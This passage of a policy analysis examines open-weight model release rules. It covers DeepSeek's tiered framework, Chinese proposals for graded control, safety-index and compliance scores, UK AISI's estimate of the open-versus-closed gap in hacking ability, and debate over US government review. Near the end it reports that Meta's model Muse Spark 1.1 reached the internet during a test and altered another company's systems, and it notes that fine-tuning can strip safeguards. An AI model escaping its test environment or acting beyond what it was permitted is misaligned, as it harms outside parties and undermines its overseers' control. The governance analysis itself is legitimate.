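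Recording the growth is useful only if it can change a decision. DeepSeek could cite cumulative risk when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that judgement could stop even an L1 release. But it has not said how large a cumulative increase it would accept, which date it will measure from, or whether it will count other developers' models. Without these details, staff could record an increase of 13 steps and still approve the next model because that model's marginal contribution was zero.

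A fixed trigger would solve most of the problem. For example, DeepSeek could require a red-line analysis for any model more than eight steps above the July 2026 level, whatever its tier. The 29-step candidate is 12 steps above that level, so it would still need the analysis even after other companies' releases had moved it into L1. DeepSeek might then decide that publication was acceptable because defenders had improved, but it would have to do the analysis first.

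### Who decides, and what others can check

DeepSeek has set up an ethics committee of at least seven people, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The committee must approve the publication of any weights rated L2 or higher. It also reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents.

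ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating models must be independent of the teams managing releases. This should make it harder for someone trying to meet a launch date to influence the test results. The committee is less independent, since it includes people who build and sell the models. If each of the seven groups sent one member, safety staff would hold one seat in seven. DeepSeek has not promised outside experts a permanent seat, and outsiders cannot see how the members vote.

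The model card will be the main public evidence that DeepSeek has followed its policy. DeepSeek promises to publish one with every general-purpose release, and each must include a statement that the company has evaluated the model under the policy. The statement will name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why DeepSeek released the model. If DeepSeek publishes a model without this statement, anyone will be able to see that it broke its promise.

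It will be harder to check whether the reasons are good. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, and the rule requires only an internal record. Readers may learn that the margin was adequate but not how large it was or what it was measured against. The lower boundaries have the same problem if the model card does not identify the reference models and tests.

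Once the weights are public, outsiders can check some of the tier decisions by running the new model and the strongest earlier open model on the same tests. If the new model is clearly better at hacking, an L1 rating was probably wrong. But they would find the mistake only after people had started downloading the model. DeepSeek could catch it sooner by giving Concordia AI or another tester the candidate model and its proposed rating before publication. Concordia AI helped write the red lines, so it would know them well but would be poorly placed to judge whether they are strict enough.

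刘 and 观察者网 both question how companies will act when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's reputation rests largely on open releases, so the first L2 or L3 model will put more pressure on the committee than an L1 model could. Withholding the weights would be strong evidence that the rule constrains DeepSeek, if the company explained its decision and was not simply keeping a valuable model for paying customers.

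### The Chinese debate over graded control

DeepSeek wrote its tiers while Chinese officials and scholars were discussing whether the state should also grade open models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe growing support for such a system, though it had not become law by August.

The most detailed reported proposal came from Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, at a discussion that the Supreme People's Court held in May 2026. Developers of basic, general-purpose open technology would register it with the authorities. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. In principle, developers would not open core technology that affects national security, or would open it only to a limited extent within a strictly controlled area.

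Like DeepSeek's framework, Chen's proposal has three levels, with publication the norm at the bottom and the exception at the top. DeepSeek compares a model's dangerous abilities with those of existing models and leaves the decision to its own committee. Under Chen's proposal, the state would decide based on how important the technology is to the country. A model with no unusual hacking or weapons ability could therefore be L1 at DeepSeek but too strategically valuable to export under Chen's proposal.

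Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models that developers may not open. It would include any model whose weights someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find security vulnerabilities. The list would avoid the upward creep in DeepSeek's tiers, because a rival's release would not make a banned ability acceptable. But it could be extremely strict. Read literally, it would ban publication of V4 Pro 0813, which Concordia AI found could help people find vulnerabilities. DeepSeek's policy would rate the same model L1, because Concordia AI's findings place it below the best open models in every area.

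The government also has reasons not to restrict open models too much. China has less computing power than the United States, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it had only 5% as much. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to them. Government agencies, banks and the military can also run an open model offline on sensitive data, without depending on a company that could cut off their access. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights added little danger to China, because few people could run the largest models at scale and the United States already had stronger ones.

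Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, considers the official position unsettled. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so officials evidently did not consider the models' risks unacceptable. He thinks officials are more likely to change their minds over a serious hacking threat to Chinese interests, or proof that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen, than over fear of political dissidents, whom the state already monitors closely.

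He also suggests that officials may feel they have time. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, new dangers will probably appear in American systems first, and Beijing could then block an upcoming release or demand specific protections. DeepSeek's strictest tier, L3, has the same weakness as Moonshot's rule about staying behind closed models, since a developer that remains six months behind might never reach it.

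In 2026, the Ministry of Commerce called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, and officials there raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences. If the government adopts binding tiers, DeepSeek's committee could still withhold a model that the state would allow it to publish, but it could no longer publish one that the state had decided to keep closed.

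## How outside bodies check the promises of many developers

DeepSeek leaves its release decisions to a committee whose votes outsiders cannot see. Most other developers are no more open about their decisions. Researchers, watchdog groups and governments therefore compare developers using the evidence they can get, and what they can establish depends on the method they use.

| Method | What assessors examine | What they can establish | What they cannot |
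|---|---|---|---|
| Document scoring | Safety frameworks, model cards, survey answers | Whether a company has made a specific commitment | Whether its staff follow it |
| Compliance scoring | Public evidence of action on a named pledge | Whether a company has shown that it kept the pledge | Whether a silent company acted in private |
| Capability tracking | Test results for open and closed models | How far open models trail closed ones at a particular skill | Whether a developer followed its own release rule |

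### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

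Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The other six companies have all published open-weight models.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- |
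| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral had not published safety frameworks by June, and reviewers found little to assess in their risk testing. Z.ai and Alibaba gained a little credit for having dedicated safety teams. The institute criticised all three Chinese companies for leaving the most extreme risks to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity". None of the nine companies, including the leading ones, had run a trial measuring how much its current flagship model helped people do harm.

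Most indicators stay the same between editions, so the institute can also track whether commitments last. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did.

The grades are already out of date for some companies because the institute stopped collecting evidence before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights and before DeepSeek published its three tiers. If the new policy raised DeepSeek's safety-framework score by two points, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by a third of a point to about 0.80, probably enough for a D-, even if the company didn't change which models it publishes.

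Mistral objected that the institute's approach penalises open models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The company said businesses that use its models can build in the safety controls they need, and that open, independently examined models are a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe.

Mistral's objection is valid for at least one indicator, which measures whether a developer prevents people from disabling safeguards through fine-tuning. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a downloaded copy. But openness does not explain most of Mistral's result, because an open developer can still publish a safety framework, describe its tests and answer the survey. Mistral did not answer the survey. Controls that a business adds to its own copy also do not stop someone else from downloading the model to misuse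 it.

Axios also noted that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share its concerns. This could affect how harshly they grade plans for controlling future systems, where all six companies in the table received an F. It matters less for simple facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

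### What the frameworks contain

METR compares safety frameworks without grading them. It looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability. Only eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and seven described tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities.

That last element matters especially for open weights, because worst-case fine-tuning is one way to bring out those abilities. METR did not find it in the frameworks of xAI or Nvidia, both of which publish weights. Eleven frameworks covered protecting weights from theft, but none of the nine elements is a rule for deciding when to publish them. The comparison predates the 2026 rewrites of Meta's and xAI's frameworks.

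SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, has graded frameworks in much more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting what their competitors already do.

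Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warned could weaken standards across the industry. Moonshot's rule about staying behind closed models and the lower boundaries of DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness.

The low scores from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are not fully independent. The institute's own reviewers assigned its grades, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to prepare material on safety frameworks.

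### Did companies keep their pledges?

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies.

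Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. The scores relied only on information the companies had made public by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. A zero meant the researchers had found no such evidence, so it did not prove that the company had broken its promise.

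The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Among companies known for open-weight models, Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Stability AI 37%. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, but only five received the point for reporting safety evaluations.

Companies earned some points easily because the commitments were vague or did not apply to them. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them made no models that produced either.

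The paper gives two averages for how well companies protected their model weights, 17% in the summary and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which counts as 0% in the first figure and 100% in the second. Both averages are low, but the scores are a poor way to compare open developers with closed ones. Meta scored zero, but anyone can already download the weights it has published. For an open developer, security matters most before publication, when a theft would take away its choice of whether to release the model.

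Meta disagreed with Wang and colleagues about how a company could meet another commitment, to share information about risks. Meta said it had done so by publishing material on its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave credit for sharing only when a company told other companies or governments something it had not made public. This distinction is useful for safety because private sharing can warn defenders about a danger before attackers learn of it.

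Compliance with the Seoul commitments is hard to count because some companies complied only in part. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled the whole pledge by the February 2025 deadline. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, divides the same results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short.

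METR's list contains frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies. METR lists any framework a company has published, including xAI's unfinished draft, while The Midas Project also judged whether the contents met the pledge. Ten companies therefore complied if weak or incomplete frameworks count, and only six if they don't. The Midas Project found vague thresholds even among the companies that passed its test.

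### How far open models trail closed ones

Several developers have justified releasing weights partly by saying that stronger closed models already exist. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It looked for the closed model whose results were most similar to an open model's, then counted the months between their releases.

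UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. The tasks ranged from some for people with little security knowledge to others for experts with over ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. On the main network, each model made ten attempts at the same 32-step attack that the agency used to test Kimi K3.

| Test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
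|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI concluded that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The two ends of the four-to-seven-month range come from GLM-5.2's results on different kinds of test, and each estimate has its own uncertainty. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not the best closed model even then, so DeepSeek's gap on that test was longer than seven months.

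UK AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had only a few networks. A model might also fail on a network because it cannot plan a long attack, even if it has the hacking skills. The short tasks gave a broader sample, but only eight were at expert level. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so a determined attacker might get somewhat better results from them.

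At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude, which partly makes up for V4 Pro's weaker ability.

The July estimate is not directly comparable with some earlier ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at 4 to 8 months using data from other organisations, but that figure was not specific to hacking. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's comparison with its own 2025 results is better evidence that the gap in hacking has narrowed.

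UK AISI also warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched the newer Mythos 5, which suggests a gap of four to five months, though this result comes from one open model on three simulated networks.

These results support the claim that open models usually trail closed ones at hacking by only a few months. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, though defenders who update slowly or lack access to the closed models gain little from it. The estimate covers only hacking, so a developer cannot use it to judge a model's biological risks.

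### What remains hidden

Outsiders can repeat a test of an open model without the developer's help. UK AISI ran the open models it tested through companies other than their developers, so neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek could alter its model during the test or refuse access. With a closed model, outsiders need the developer's service and cannot be sure that it still runs the same version.

But testing the weights cannot reveal how the company decided to publish them. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues compared developers' release practices and found no common standard, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta had published Llama 4 without a public assessment under its own safety framework, in which it had not promised one. Mistral had published rules for filtering users' requests but had not described further tests of dangerous abilities.

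They wrote that outsiders had no way to verify whether companies followed their frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Regulators now have more power to find out. The EU's AI Office can demand internal documents, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that the California law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Customers and independent researchers still see mainly what companies choose to publish.

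Scores based on published documents favour companies that write well about safety. A developer that publishes a detailed framework and ignores it will score higher than one that tests carefully and publishes nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. DeepSeek may be an example, since it reportedly assessed its models' most serious risks without publishing the results. But readers have no good reason to give a company credit for tests they cannot examine, and a low score may encourage the company to publish the results.

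The institute surveyed companies to try to fill some of these gaps. Meta and Z.ai answered, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. The institute also asked about companies' financial and governance ties to their outside testers, because a tester that depends on a developer for work may hesitate to publish a damaging result. Reviewers thought that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited their testers' independence.

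A test result can be correct even if the developer paid for it, and terms like those in Concordia AI's contract with DeepSeek remove the most direct forms of pressure on testers. Government agencies and charities that take no money from the developer avoid this conflict of interest, but they may get less access, as Fangcun AI did with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The most useful reports would state who paid, who could block publication and what the testers were allowed to examine.

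### Should US government review cover open models?

Government review before release could give outsiders some influence while the release can still be stopped. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that required a framework for testing advanced models. In *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the review to build on CAISI's voluntary agreements to test developers' models for national security risks.

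The administration previewed the framework to companies in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

The exclusion followed a public dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government review of both open and closed models, according to 观察者网's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, had signed a letter supporting open-weight models and urging policymakers not to restrict or ban them prematurely. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not sign. Many of these companies have a commercial interest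 in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a business decision to publish weights should not exempt a model from safety checks. MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. A testing company's mistake let it reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and it altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no reason to test that version less rigorously. He wants Congress to make the government's reviews permanent and mandatory, with public accountability, and to ban models that fail.

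Users can remove an open model's safeguards, but reviewers can test the model after worst-case fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is a better answer than MacCarthy's to the objection that reviewing the safeguards is pointless. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning, or train another model on the closed models' answers. That reply is fairly weak, because a company that hosts a model can screen fine-tuning and close accounts.

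Enforcement is a more serious problem. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy responds that the government could act against the sites that distribute a banned model and the cloud companies that run it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) agrees that legal controls can still work after publication, but only if they are applied at the right points.

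Such a ban would work better for large models than for small ones. Most people who want to run a model as large as Kimi K3 need a hosting company, which a government could regulate. But a model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B is small enough to run at home, so a ban would do little about copies that people already had. A review before publication avoids this problem, but only if the developer is willing to wait or the government can compel it to.

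American developers could also lose ground if they had to wait for approval while Chinese competitors did not. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles, but that it also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban because it would leave the global market for open models to China. He accepts that open models will probably need their own safety rules, and proposes that the government promise to pay American developers for models that meet set performance and safety standards. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor", or legal protection for companies that meet certain conditions.

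MacCarthy would deal with the imbalance by making compliance a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether it is open or closed, American or foreign. He thinks this would also give China a reason to cooperate on safety. The condition might work for companies that want American customers, but a developer could still give up that market and publish its weights elsewhere.

The review itself has also drawn objections. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned that a fixed regulatory process would be out of date within 48 hours of being completed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the existing framework voluntary "in name only". Smaller companies that work with open weights told Fortune that they did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Extending a secret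 process to open models would let the government see more of the evidence, but the public still could not check whether officials applied the same standard to every developer.

CAISI can already test some foreign open models without a new rule. It tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but it had no power to delay the release. A broader American review could make such tests routine, but to affect a release like K3's, the government would also need to persuade the developer to wait for the results, perhaps by offering access to the American market.
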